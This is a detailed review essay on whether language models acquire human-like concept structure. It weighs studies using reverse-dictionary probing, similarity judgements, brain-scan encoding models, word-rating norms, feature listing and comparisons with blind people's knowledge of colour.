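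The demonstrations came from a random fifth of the objects and the test questions from the rest. Only the intended word or a listed synonym counted as correct. LLaMA3-70B was right 79.5% of the time after one demonstration and 89.5% after 24, and more demonstrations added little. Twenty-four demonstrations can't teach a model what nearly 1,500 other objects are, so that knowledge must have come from its training, and the demonstrations mainly show it which task to do.

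### Is the model just looking words up?

A model could succeed by storing pairs of descriptions and words. To test this, Xu and colleagues put a misleading demonstration in the prompt. It paired the same description the model would be asked about with a wrong label, which was a random capital letter, a string of random letters or an unrelated word. When this was the only demonstration, LLaMA3-70B copied the wrong label. As the researchers added correct demonstrations of other objects, it shifted to the right word. For example, after "a sour yellow citrus fruit => Q" and enough correct pairs about cribs and hammers, it would tend to answer "lemon". The smaller LLaMA3-8B was much worse at this, especially when the wrong label was a meaningless letter or string.

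Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model infers a concept from its relations to other concepts. The control supports only the weaker conclusion that the model isn't simply copying from the prompt. The model might still be recalling a definition from its training text, and the extra demonstrations may only show it that the answers should be ordinary English words.

Xu and colleagues' other tests are better evidence against recall. When they replaced the definitions with new ones written by GPT-3.5 and checked by hand, accuracy was 83.0%, which is too high for a model that had only memorised the original wording. When they put the words of each description in random order, accuracy was still 77.5%. They emphasise the drop, which shows that the model makes some use of sentence structure. But much of the task seems to need only the right set of words, since "fruit yellow sour citrus"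 identifies a lemon in any order. Accuracy was 71.6% on 21,402 concepts from WordNet, a large lexical database that includes verbs and abstract words, so the results on everyday objects probably overstate how well the method works for the vocabulary as a whole.

### One arrangement across prompts and models

Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare how concepts were arranged under different prompts. The arrangement from prompts with one demonstration had a correlation of 0.80 with the arrangement from prompts with 120 demonstrations. With 24 demonstrations, the correlation was 0.97. Prompts that led to better answers also led to arrangements closer to the one from 120 demonstrations.

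They call this arrangement context-independent. "Context" here means the other pairs in the prompt, which all had the same format and came from the same database. The experiment shows that the choice and number of examples make little difference once there are enough, but not that the word "lemon" has the same neighbours in a recipe as in a complaint about a used car.

The models that got more than 70% of the words right also resembled one another in how they arranged concepts, while those below 50% differed from the better models and from each other. Usama and Chang had found that untrained networks can look alike merely because they process the same problems. That cannot fully explain the similarity here, because the weak models received the same prompts as the strong ones.

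Xu and colleagues also found that the closer a model's arrangement was to LLaMA3-70B's, the better it did on average across a set of standard tests of language understanding and reasoning (ρ = 0.83). This is weaker evidence than it seems that the arrangement helps models do well on the tests, because LLaMA3-70B was the largest model in the study and had the most training data. A model could both resemble it and do well simply because it was large and well trained. About half of the models are also snapshots of three models partway through training, so there are far fewer than 67 independent cases.

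A theoretical result suggests why separately trained models might agree. *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, assumes that text arises from hidden concepts, each of which has a limited number of possible values. For example, the topic of a sentence might or might not be a citrus fruit. Under some further conditions, the vectors that next-token prediction produces approximately encode

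$$\log P(\text{concept} \mid \text{text so far})$$

After "She grated the zest of the", the probability of citrus might be 0.9, with a natural logarithm of about −0.1. After "She parked the", it might be 0.001, with a logarithm of about −6.9. Two models that predict well would estimate the same probabilities, so they should have related vectors. But the theorem assumes that human-interpretable concepts generate the text, so it can't show whether the concepts people use are the ones that best explain what they write.

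### Do the concepts match people's?

Xu and colleagues compared LLaMA3-70B's vectors with several kinds of human judgement. They also tested older word vectors, including FastText and DeConf. FastText is related to word2vec and has one vector per word, while DeConf combines word2vec with WordNet to give each sense of a word its own vector.

SimLex-999 contains people's ratings of how similar 999 pairs of concepts are, as distinct from how strongly they are associated. Lemon and fish, for example, often go together but are not very similar. The model's similarities had a rank correlation of 0.776 with the human ratings, against 0.464 for FastText. On a different set of ratings, of how related two words are, FastText did as well as LLaMA3-70B (0.753 and 0.755). FastText, the older method, already captured which words go together, so the language model's advantage was in distinguishing similarity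 from association.

The odd-one-out task is a harder comparison because people judged photographs. They saw three objects and chose the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains how the third object affects which two seem most alike. Milk may go with a tomato if the third object is a table, because both are food, but it may go with wine if wine replaces the table. To predict each choice, Xu and colleagues found the two objects with the most similar vectors and picked the remaining one. Their predictions matched 52.4% of more than 450,000 human choices, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

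The noise ceiling was 67.7%, because people often disagree on this task. LLaMA3-70B therefore covered about 56% of the distance from chance to the ceiling:

$$\frac{52.4 - 33.3}{67.7 - 33.3} \approx 0.56$$

The same calculation gives 30% for FastText and 48% for DeConf.

The model was most likely to err when a human choice depended mainly on colour. Xu and colleagues worked out which property mattered most in each choice, using an earlier analysis of the human choices that describes each object by 66 properties. The seven properties with the highest failure rates were all colours, including yellow, green and red, followed by texture and shape. Someone shown a lemon, a canary and a lime might pick the lime as the odd one out because the other two are yellow, and the model would tend to miss a choice like that.

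The model did better on categories. Xu and colleagues took 962 objects from 23 categories, such as animals, tools and furniture. They assigned each object to the category whose average vector was nearest, leaving that object out of the average.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | DeConf | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings, SimLex-999 (rank correlation) | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 | |
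| Odd-one-out choices correct | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% | 67.7% |
| Objects in the right category | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% | |

They also used existing human ratings on 52 scales, such as the size or speed of animals. For the size of animals, they told the model which animal was at each end, subtracted the vector for "ant" from the vector for "whale", and treated the result as a direction from small to large. An animal's predicted size depended on how far its vector lay in that direction. The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.817. The correlation was above 0.5 on 48 of the 52 scales and lowest for the age of clothing. Removing the two extreme items from each scale lowered the median only to 0.795. This is good evidence that the model's vectors contain graded knowledge as well as categories.

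However, the comparison with older vectors is not quite even, because LLaMA3-70B started from a definition, while FastText had only the word. Definitions usually begin by naming the kind of thing, so those of "lemon" and "lime" are both likely to include "citrus" and "fruit". So part of the human-like arrangement may already be in the definitions. DeConf, which draws on WordNet, came fairly close to LLaMA3-70B on categories and odd-one-out choices, which suggests that reference works account for some of the difference. But DeConf was far behind on SimLex-999, so reference works are unlikely to account for all of it.

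Next-token prediction may also be an inefficient way to learn human-like similarities. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that models with an additional training signal based on concepts matched people's ratings of sentence similarity better than the baselines did, and that the match improved as the signal was given more weight.

### Predicting the brain's response to a photograph

The THINGS project also includes brain scans. Three volunteers looked at 8,740 photographs of 720 objects over 12 sessions, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recorded changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. For each voxel, Xu and colleagues averaged the responses to all the photographs of an object. They fitted an encoding model to predict this average from the vector LLaMA3-70B produced when given only a written description of the object. They tested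 the encoding model on objects left out of the fitting.

The predictions were better than chance across much of the visual cortex. They were most accurate in later visual areas that respond strongly to particular categories, such as faces, bodies and places. They were also somewhat accurate in the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges. A vector that distinguishes animals from tools could predict some of this response even if the model has not learned about edges, because photographs of animals and tools tend to differ in outline and background.

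To find out what the text-derived vectors were missing, Xu and colleagues compared them with the 66 properties from the human odd-one-out choices. They fitted one encoding model to each set of numbers and another to both together. If $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a voxel's response that an encoding model explains, then for sets $A$ and $B$

$$\text{unique to } A = R^2_{AB} - R^2_B \qquad\quad \text{shared} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{AB}$$

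Suppose the language model's vectors explain 30% of the variation, the human-derived properties explain 35%, and both together explain 38%. Then 3% is unique to the language model, 8% is unique to the human-derived properties, and they share 27%. In the real data, the two sets shared much of what they explained in the later visual areas. The human-derived properties uniquely explained more in the early areas, and the language model's unique contribution was modest. When Xu and colleagues predicted each of the 66 properties from the language model's vectors, they did worst on colour, followed by texture and shape. They suggest that text may be an inefficient source of this information or may lack some of it.

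Some of the gap may come from the descriptions used. A definition describes lemons in general, but the volunteers saw particular lemons on particular backgrounds. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), people who had been in a scanner arranged 100 photographs by similarity. Vectors that models produced from captions alone matched these arrangements better than vectors from image networks did. But the caption vectors came from text-embedding models, so the result is weaker evidence about next-token prediction.

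### Can the wrong model fit best?

Fitted regressions are flexible, so different models may predict the same data almost equally well. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this makes the wrong model look best. They fitted 20 image networks to the human odd-one-out choices from THINGS. Then they used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, about as random as people's, and fitted all 20 networks from scratch to those choices. If the method is reliable, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

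Avitan and Golan repeated this with each network as the generator. The right network won less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million choices to fit, and less than half the time with 100,000, compared with 5% for guessing. Holding the number of adjustable weights constant did not help. One network, a version of CLIP, regularly won on choices that other networks had generated. Restricting the fitting made the right network easier to identify, but the networks then predicted the real human choices less well.

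This problem barely affects Xu and colleagues' results on similarity ratings, odd-one-out choices and categories. They computed these directly from the vectors, adjusting only which of two similarity measures they used. The scales for size and speed used just two examples each.

The brain results are more open to doubt, because they depend on a separate regression for every voxel. The ranking of models is doubtful, including the conclusion that LLaMA3-70B's vectors are closer to the brain's representations than FastText's. The basic finding that vectors learned from text contain information about brain responses to pictures is safer, because the regressions worked on objects they had not been fitted to. The finding that the models are weak on colour is also fairly safe, because the weakness appears in the odd-one-out errors, where there was no fitting.

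Avitan and Golan simulated only behaviour, and they say their results do not show how serious the problem is for brain recordings. Their test was also easier in one respect than comparing models with people, because the candidates always included the network that generated the data. When researchers compare models with people, none of the candidates is the human brain that produced the data.

### What other comparisons with people found

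Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used the same objects but asked models to make the choices themselves. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which received the objects' names and descriptions, and the same number from Gemini Pro Vision, which received the photographs. For each model, they worked out 66 properties that best explained its choices, as earlier researchers had done for people. Many of these properties were easy to interpret, such as being an animal or food.

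Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 properties corresponded closely to a human one, as did 42 of Gemini's. ChatGPT had no properties for colour or shape, but it made some finer distinctions than people did, for example between frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini had properties for roundness and graininess but none for red or black. As with LLaMA3-70B, agreement with people was good on kinds of object and poor on colour.

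Ramidi and Scharp cite this study as evidence that people and models share a structure of concepts. It is good evidence of that, but it cannot show that next-token prediction produced the structure, because both models also had post-training. The brain comparison is even less direct, because Du and colleagues used CLIP to predict each model's properties for a new set of photographs. ChatGPT's apparent match with the visual cortex therefore depends partly on a network trained on images.

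Du and colleagues' brain results also illustrate Avitan and Golan's concern. When they compared patterns of similarity without fitting weights, ChatGPT's properties did about 60% as well as the human-derived ones and Gemini's about 85%. When they used a more flexible method, fitting a regression for each voxel, the figures were 90% and nearly 100%, which made the two models harder to tell apart.

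The closest thing to an independent check on Xu and colleagues is *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked each of 77 open models roughly 35,000 questions such as "Which is more like a lion, a banjo or a car?" They used each model's answers to build a map of 128 objects, then measured how well it could be rotated and scaled to fit a map built from human choices. Instruction tuning, the usual first step of post-training, was the strongest predictor of a good fit. Training on images gave no advantage. It was associated with a slightly worse fit after controlling for other differences between models, though few of the models had trained on images.

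This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that prediction alone is enough, because base models are hard to question. A poor map could mean that a model organises objects differently from people or that it answers questions badly. Xu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reading the vectors. But instruction tuning may change how a model organises concepts, and questions alone cannot show which explanation is right.

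FastText also did notably well in Studdiford and colleagues' comparison, despite being far smaller than any of the language models. They had chosen the 128 objects to vary in familiarity, size, and whether they were living or man-made. Simple statistics about which words occur together may be enough to make such broad distinctions. If so, we can learn little from a good match on them about what larger models add.

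Researchers also disagree about whether images help. Du and colleagues found that Gemini, which received the photographs, was closer to people than ChatGPT, while Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from training on images. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) describes a similar split among 2025 studies of brain data. In one, models trained on images as well as text matched the brain data better. In another, language-only models did as well as or better than some multimodal models.

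### What "without real-world grounding" can mean

Xu and colleagues are right that LLaMA3-70B needed no pictures and no human ratings of its answers to arrange everyday objects much as people do. But the people who wrote its training text had contact with those objects, and nearly all of them could see. The definitions in the prompts also came from people, and someone had to look at lemons before a dictionary could call them yellow. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that a powerful enough learner exposed to language acquires a compressed model of the world. If so, Xu and colleagues' result shows that a learner can acquire human-like structure through other people's contact with the world, but not that the structure could exist without anyone's contact with it.

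All the comparisons also measure how concepts relate to one another. Xu and colleagues say their findings support conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Someone who thinks the meaning of "lemon" also requires a link to actual lemons can accept every number they report and still say that the link is missing.

It is also unclear whether the model uses this structure when it writes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model does not necessarily draw on these representations as it produces text token by token. In the reverse dictionary task, the model evidently does use them, because the vector at the arrow leads almost directly to the next word. But ordinary sentences don't contain definitions followed by arrows, so this result may not apply to them. The correlation with scores on other tests doesn't show that the model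 uses the structure either, because better models may have both a better arrangement and better scores without one causing the other.

An intervention like those on Othello-GPT would be more informative. Researchers could take the difference between the vectors for "lemon" and "lime" from the reverse dictionary task and add it to the model's activations while it processes a recipe that includes a lemon. If the model then described the fruit as green and otherwise continued the recipe sensibly, that would be good evidence that it uses the same representation in the recipe as in the reverse dictionary task.

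## Do models rate and describe words as people do?

Psychologists often study how people think of things by asking them to rate words. They might ask how easy a lemon is to picture or, on a scale from 0 to 5, how much people experience it by tasting. The average answers for thousands of words make up collections called norms, which researchers use mostly to choose words for experiments. Researchers can also ask a language model the same questions and compare its answers with people's. This is much easier than analysing the model's vectors, but the answers also depend on how the model interprets the question, and nearly all the results come from models that have had post-training.

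Two collections of norms appear in most of these comparisons. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people, with an average age of about 22, rated 5,553 English words on scales such as valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting or calming) and imageability (how easy to picture). For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 online workers rated about 40,000 words for how strongly they experience each one through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, which covers sensations inside the body such as hunger.

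### Asking a model how a flower smells

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put these questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. This is a different team from the one that ran the reverse dictionary task. They used the 4,442 words that appear in both collections, and for the Glasgow scales they also used the rest of the Glasgow words. Each model received nearly the same instructions as people had, and a list of words to rate. Asked to rate how arousing words are from 1 to 9, for example, a model might give "foxy" an 8 and "habit" a 3. The models at first answered the Lancaster questions by pointing out that they have no body, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

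In the main test, Xu and colleagues correlated the ratings of pairs of people who had rated the same words, then did the same for each person paired with a single run of a model. They counted a model as agreeing with people as well as people agree with one another if its correlations with people were not reliably lower than the correlations between people. They made 72 such comparisons, one for each of the four models on each of the 18 scales.

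| Kind of rating | Sample question about "flower" | Comparisons | Model agreed as well as people do | GPT-4's part in these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or action (7 scales) | How arousing is it? | 28 | 16 (57%) | 7 |
| Senses (6 scales) | How much do human beings experience it by smelling? | 24 | 4 (17%) | 4 |
| Actions (5 scales) | How much do human beings experience it through actions of the torso? | 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 |

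GPT-4 accounted for every success on senses and actions. The other three models fell short on all 11 of those scales.

Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is an easier standard than it sounds. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with some personal variation, and two people's ratings correlate at $r$. A rater who gave exactly the shared opinion would correlate with each person at $\sqrt{r}$. If $r$ is 0.49, the rater's correlation with each person is 0.7, which is higher than people's correlation with one another. A model trained on millions of people's writing might well come close to the shared opinion. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, found that GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at least as well as a typical person's did in all but one of the datasets where he could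 make the comparison.

A model that succeeds in Xu and colleagues' test can reproduce the common view of words. The failures are more informative because the models did worse than one ordinary rater on most of the sensory and action scales. Sample size doesn't explain the drop from the Glasgow scales. The researchers had 105 pairs of people for each sensory scale, compared with 22,730 for each Glasgow scale, and a smaller sample makes a model's shortfall harder to detect.

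Words with similar ratings on one scale can differ on others. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is much more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, treating each word's ratings within a group of scales as a vector. The two GPT models matched people only slightly less well on the senses than on the Glasgow scales, but much less well on actions. PaLM and Gemini matched people much less well on both. PaLM's figures are the least reliable, because it gave no ratings for many of the words.

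Controlling for how concrete each word is made little difference to the results.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' weakness on actions. People may write less about how they move than about what they see, or knowledge of actions may depend more on having a body. People may also agree less about actions, which would leave a model less of a consensus to learn. In Trott and Bergen (2026), *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, participants rated ambiguous words in sentences, such as "bat" in "He saw the furry bat". On average, one person's ratings correlated with the mean of everyone else's at 0.64 for the senses, but only 0.47 for actions. This probably explains some of the low correlations on action words. It can't fully explain the failures in the table, because models there were judged against people's own level of agreement.

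### How later models do

Xu and colleagues collected the GPT ratings in mid-2023, and all four models are now old. They also checked DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model, and found it comparable to GPT-4.

Small models do badly. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models, from Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights up to OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same two collections. As before, the models agreed with people more on the Glasgow scales than on the sense ratings, where even GPT-4o's correlations were low. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste on average. GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, gave it 0.01.

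Gemma's answer probably doesn't reflect a lack of information about how strongly lemons taste. Conde and colleagues kept the original wording, which asks how much "you" experience something by tasting, and "not at all" might be a reasonable answer for a program without a tongue. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a literal reading of the question.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports the largest set of newer results. It tested 21 models on another set of norms, with 751 nouns and 14 scales. The models rated statements of the form "I relate this word to...", with endings such as colour, taste and smell, or emotion. The best models from early 2026 gave sensory ratings close to people's. Across five sensory scales, the average correlation with people's ratings was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.85 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1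 Pro. Size seems to matter a great deal. In the Gemma 3 family, the average sensory correlation rose from −0.09 for the model with 4 billion weights to 0.70 for the one with 27 billion.

The same three models were still weak on actions, scoring 0.39, 0.43 and 0.12 on self-motion, the collection's only action scale. The highest score, 0.69, came from a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, which did poorly on the senses. This small model seems unlikely to have learned more about movement than Gemini 3.1 Pro. More likely, the models interpreted the statement about motion differently from one another, and some interpreted it differently from people.

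Emotion is easier for models to rate. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o rated words and pictures on five emotion scales, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. Its ratings of the same item varied less between runs than people's ratings varied from one person to another, as one would expect if it gives people's shared opinion.

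### Did pictures help?

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues argued that the images had made the newer models more like people. If so, the gains should be largest on the scales most closely tied to vision. The researchers measured this tie by correlating people's ratings on each scale with their ratings of visual experience. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste. Across scales, the strength of the tie explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement on GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

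This is better evidence than an overall gain would be, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than vision. It was newer and more capable, and OpenAI has not disclosed most of how it trained either model. GPT-3.5 also already agreed with individual people at least as well as they agreed with one another on valence, dominance and arousal, which are among the less visual scales, so GPT-4 had little room to improve on them.

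GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Pictures should hardly affect taste, so something else must have caused much of that change. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4 overall, though it takes only text.

Later comparisons give little support to the idea that images help. Conde and colleagues found that the three models in their study that can process images were no better than the others on the visual scale. Chlapanis and colleagues compared text-only and image-handling versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at two sizes. The text-only version agreed better with people's ratings at both sizes (0.51 against 0.46 for the smaller, 0.70 against 0.52 for the larger). But the versions may also differ in their text data and post-training. A clean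 test would be to train the same network twice on the same text, once with pictures and once without.

Ratings may also be too coarse to detect what models learn from pictures. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (2024), Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and Sean Trott used a method from experiments on people to test whether models trained on pictures and text pick up physical details that a sentence implies but doesn't state. For instance, a sentence about an egg in a frying pan implies that the egg is out of its shell. Across four preregistered studies (with analyses set in advance), the models were sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to size, orientation or volume. Even for colour and shape, they did not fully account for how people responded in the same task. Learning from pictures therefore seems to give models some links between words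 and appearances, though fewer than people have.

### What comes to mind for "sympathy"

A rating question names the property to judge. Psychologists also use a freer method, in which people list whatever comes to mind for a word. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two experiments of this kind with their 21 models, using abstract words such as "justice" and "theory". Theories of embodied cognition hold that people understand such words partly through the feelings, situations and sensations that go with them.

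The first experiment used 293 abstract nouns from a German study, translated into English. The researchers prompted each model for four properties that come to mind spontaneously, giving "sympathy: hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example. A coder then assigned each property to one of four categories: things you can sense ("hug"), social properties ("friends"), emotions or internal states ("joy"), and verbal associations ("sun"). The researchers ran each model ten times because the German study had ten participants for each word.

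Emotions and internal states made up 32.5% of the properties people listed, compared with 13.5% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verbal associations made up 26.0% of the properties people listed, compared with 44.7% for GPT-5.4 and 48.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models listed sensory and social properties about as often as people did.

Two lists can contain the same number of emotions overall but attach them to different words. For each word, Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of properties that fell into each of four categories, such as emotions, for people and for the model. They correlated people's shares with the model's across the 293 words and averaged the correlations for the four categories. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, scored 0.38. The researchers estimated that a second group of people would score about 0.97. Larger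 models did no better than smaller ones, and the models' lists were much more like one another's than like people's.

In the second experiment, which used different words, instructions and categories, the best score on abstract words was 0.37, with a ceiling of 0.92. The translation from German is therefore unlikely to have caused the low scores. The best score on concrete words was 0.53, which is also far below the ceiling of 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, because models did better on concrete words.

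They checked several other explanations. Asking for 8 or 12 properties did not bring the models much closer to people, and asking them to recall personal experiences made the match worse. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of helped somewhat, raising Claude Opus 4.6's match from 0.27 to 0.34. Ten answers from one model vary less than answers from ten people, but pooling the answers of all 21 models gave a match of only 0.39.

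The most relevant test used base models, which are trained only to predict text. Two produced usable lists when the prompt included three examples. The base version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scored 0.45, and the post-trained version scored 0.36 on the same prompt. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, the scores were 0.41 and 0.37. Both base models listed more emotions than their post-trained versions, though still fewer than people, and nearly as many or more verbal associations. Post-training may therefore cause part of the gap between models and people, but most of it appears to be there before post-training. The evidence is limited because the examples in the prompt also shifted what the base models listed.

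### Can a model code another model's answers?

The models produced too many properties to sort by hand, so Chlapanis and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to code them in the first experiment. Two of the researchers also coded about 2,000 of the properties. Gemini's labels matched the human labels 67.2% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 68.9% of the time. Using the human labels instead of Gemini's changed the average score by only 0.014. Gemini therefore coded about as well as the researchers, but the task is difficult enough that two people often disagree.

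The ceiling of 0.97 is an estimate of how well two groups of people would match if the same team coded both. But one team coded the people's lists in the original study, and Gemini coded the models' lists eight years later. If the two applied the categories differently, even a model that answered exactly as people do would score lower, so the true ceiling is probably below 0.97. In the second experiment, the researchers could compare their coder with the original labels. The coder matched those labels 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than two human coders had agreed with each other. Differences in coding are unlikely to explain all of the gap of about 0.6, but they may well explain some of it.

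### The same models know the answers when asked

In the rating task, the same models came much closer to people. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people across the 14 scales, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.87. For a fairer comparison, Chlapanis and colleagues also looked at only the 93 words and three categories that the two tasks share. On these, the models reached 78% of the ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

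The models evidently have information about which abstract words go with emotions, but use it less than people do when nobody mentions emotion. To look for this information inside a model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something people can recognise, which the individual numbers in the activations rarely do.

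The researchers studied two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion weights. They collected 425 nouns and wrote or gathered ten riddle-like sentences for each, with the noun missing from the end. For "surprise", one sentence describes friends jumping out of the dark on your birthday. They recorded which features were active just before the missing word and kept those that responded to several nouns of the same kind. They then compared these features' activity with people's ratings of a different set of words. For most scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. On some sensory scales, it matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did.

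Picking the best of many features, like picking the best of many layers, makes such correlations higher than they would be on new ratings. An intervention gives better evidence that the features influence which properties the model lists. In the smaller model, the researchers held one feature at a high value and repeated the listing task. Doing this with a social feature raised social properties by 14.7%, and doing it with an emotion feature raised emotions and internal states by 9.4%. The effects for sensory and motor features were about 5%.

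Steering the model in this way did not make its lists match people's. Increasing emotion for every word does not match it to the right words, and the researchers treat the experiment only as a check that they had labelled the features sensibly. The features are also broad, and the best available one for the senses responded mainly to food. These features may track which topics go with a word, and the experiment does not show that the model recreates any sensation or feeling.

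### Teaching a model people's ratings

If models already have much of the information, a little training on ratings might be enough to bring it out. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on people's Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words, with one question for each word and scale. On 1,572 other words, the match between its ratings and people's, measured by representational similarity analysis, rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

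Training on some scales also helped with others. Another copy of the model trained only on Dutch speakers' ratings of Dutch words for the six senses. Its match with people on English words rose to 0.58. On the action scales, which its training had not included, the match rose from 0.11 to 0.35. A third copy trained on multiple-choice questions about perception and improved very little at rating words.

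The tuned model had to rate how strongly people experience certain words by touch, without having received any ratings for those words. Whatever it used to tell them apart must have come from its earlier training. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini's poor ratings before tuning greatly understated what it had learned, though some of the improvement may have come from learning how people use a scale from 0 to 5.

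Wu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that tuning reorganised the model's representations. They point out that tuning changed which words the model rated most accurately. But they use "representations" to mean the ratings themselves. They did not examine the network's vectors, so the result is equally compatible with a model that had the right information before tuning and learned to express it better in its ratings. GPT-4o-mini can also process images, so the experiment does not show that the information came from text.

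The result also weakens Xu and colleagues' argument that post-training should not much affect their conclusions, since developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. General post-training is different from training on ratings, but in Wu and colleagues' experiment, fairly little tuning changed a model's ratings a great deal. Low agreement between a chatbot's ratings and people's is therefore weak evidence about what the chatbot learned from next-token prediction.

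### What does a rating measure?

When a person rates "rose" for smell, we assume they think of smelling roses, but they may also be reporting what everybody knows. A woman born without a sense of smell could give "rose" a 5 and "justice" a 0, closely matching other people's ratings, because she would know that roses have a strong scent even though she wouldn't know what it is like.

The same doubt applies to a model's ratings, especially after Xu and colleagues changed the question to ask about "human beings". They argue that the model still has to use internal representations it learned from human writing, so its answers reflect humanity's collective concepts. That seems right, but then good ratings are evidence that the model knows how people experience roses. They don't show that it has the sensory content of the concept.

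Trott and Bergen tested whether human ratings contain something that text lacks by seeing whether they help to predict other human judgements. People had judged how closely related the meanings of an ambiguous word were in pairs of sentences, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Trott and Bergen tried to predict these judgements from two measures: the distance between a language model's vectors for the two uses of the word, and the distance between people's ratings of the two uses on the 11 scales of senses and actions. For all 12 language models they tried, the two distances together predicted the judgements better than either did alone.

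This suggests that people draw on sensory and bodily knowledge that those models' vectors did not fully capture. But the 12 models were fairly small, and Trott had already replaced people's ratings with GPT-4's in a similar analysis. The statistical model explained 71.8% of the variation in people's judgements with GPT-4's ratings and 71.9% with human ratings. So GPT-4's ratings of how lamb smells, feels and tastes, for example, helped predict which meanings people find related almost as well as human ratings did.

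## How much can be learned about colour without seeing it?

A person blind from birth can feel a lemon's shape, smell its skin and taste its juice, but cannot see its colour. They have to learn what "yellow" means mostly from what other people say and write, much as a text-only model does. In 1690 John Locke doubted that they could learn much this way. He thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that yellow was a texture.

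### What a blind child knew about looking

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl named Kelli for their book *Language and Experience* (1985). When told to look up, Kelli kept her head still and raised her hands. When told she could touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it. Once she was allowed to look, she explored it with her hands. She also understood that sighted people look with their eyes, and that a person can look without seeing. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that Kelli knew at four that physical things have colours and that only eyes can detect them. So she did not make the mistake that Locke expected. She also knew that her dog was golden and that grass was green.

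Blind adults know a good deal about how colours relate to one another. In a 2018 study by Armin Saysani and colleagues, some blind people's similarity ratings for colours produced a map resembling the colour wheel. In 2021 the same team had 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people rate nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and calm to angry. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) reanalysed these ratings in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* and found agreement of 0.35 within the blind group and 0.49 within the sighted group, where 1 is perfect agreement. Blind people vary more, but many share sighted people's associations.

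### Sorting animals by colour

Blind people have more trouble with the colours of particular things. Kim and colleagues gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print. They sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals together. They also measured how easy each property is to describe, by calculating how likely it was that two words picked at random from sighted people's descriptions of an animal's pile were the same.

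| Property | Match between blind and sighted groups | Chance that two descriptive words were the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans because all three are white, but the blind group formed no such piles. Colour was the easiest property to describe, so blind people should have done best on it if they had learned what animals look like mainly from descriptions.

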